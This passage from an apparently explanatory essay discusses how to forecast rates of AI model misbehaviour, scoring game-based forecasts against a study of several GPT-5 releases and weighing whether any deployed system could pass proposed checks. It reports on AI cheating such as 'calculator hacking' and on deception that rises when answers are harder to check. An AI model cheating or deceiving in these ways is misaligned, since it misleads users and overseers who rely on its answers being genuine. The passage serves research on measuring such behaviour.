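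The method was more useful when behaviour changed. Among the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, its prediction was more accurate than the previous rate for 8. Williams and colleagues also found that, across several GPT-5 releases, it correctly predicted the direction of 12 out of 13 large changes, while forecasts from deliberately difficult test prompts were right about 7. It could also be badly wrong. It predicted that calculator hacking, a form of cheating, would appear in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2.

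A game is most likely to improve forecasts when a company is about to change the payoffs, for example by making answers harder to check, because last month's rate doesn't reflect the change. The modeller should decide in advance how to score the forecasts, then compare the game's forecasts over many such changes with the rate before each change and with a simulation of the kind Williams and colleagues ran. If the game's errors are no smaller on average, it has failed as a forecasting tool, even if some of its predictions were right.

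### Whether any deployed system could pass

One objection to these checks is that no deployed assistant could pass all of them, so modellers who required every check might never be able to make a forecast. Companies may replace models before behaviour settles, nobody has measured users' payoffs well, and an AI's stated preferences change with context. Most researchers also can't see the necessary data. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally don't have access to real conversations, which companies usually can't share because they are private.

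The objection is right about a precise forecast such as 25%, which needs all six checks. A weaker claim, such as that deception will rise when checking gets harder, needs only evidence of how the AI and its users rank the outcomes, a process that makes the AI respond to that change, and a controlled comparison. The modeller doesn't need the exact value of any payoff.

Williams and colleagues also showed that some of the checks are practical for a commercial product. They named the system, registered their forecasts and reported that a simple rival had done as well. They found that forecasts based on conversations from a public dataset were weaker but still informative, so outside researchers can do part of this work without a company's records. None of this required payoffs, so it doesn't show that anyone can measure an assistant's payoffs well enough to predict a rate. A modeller who can't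 measure them that well can still predict the direction of a change and test it.
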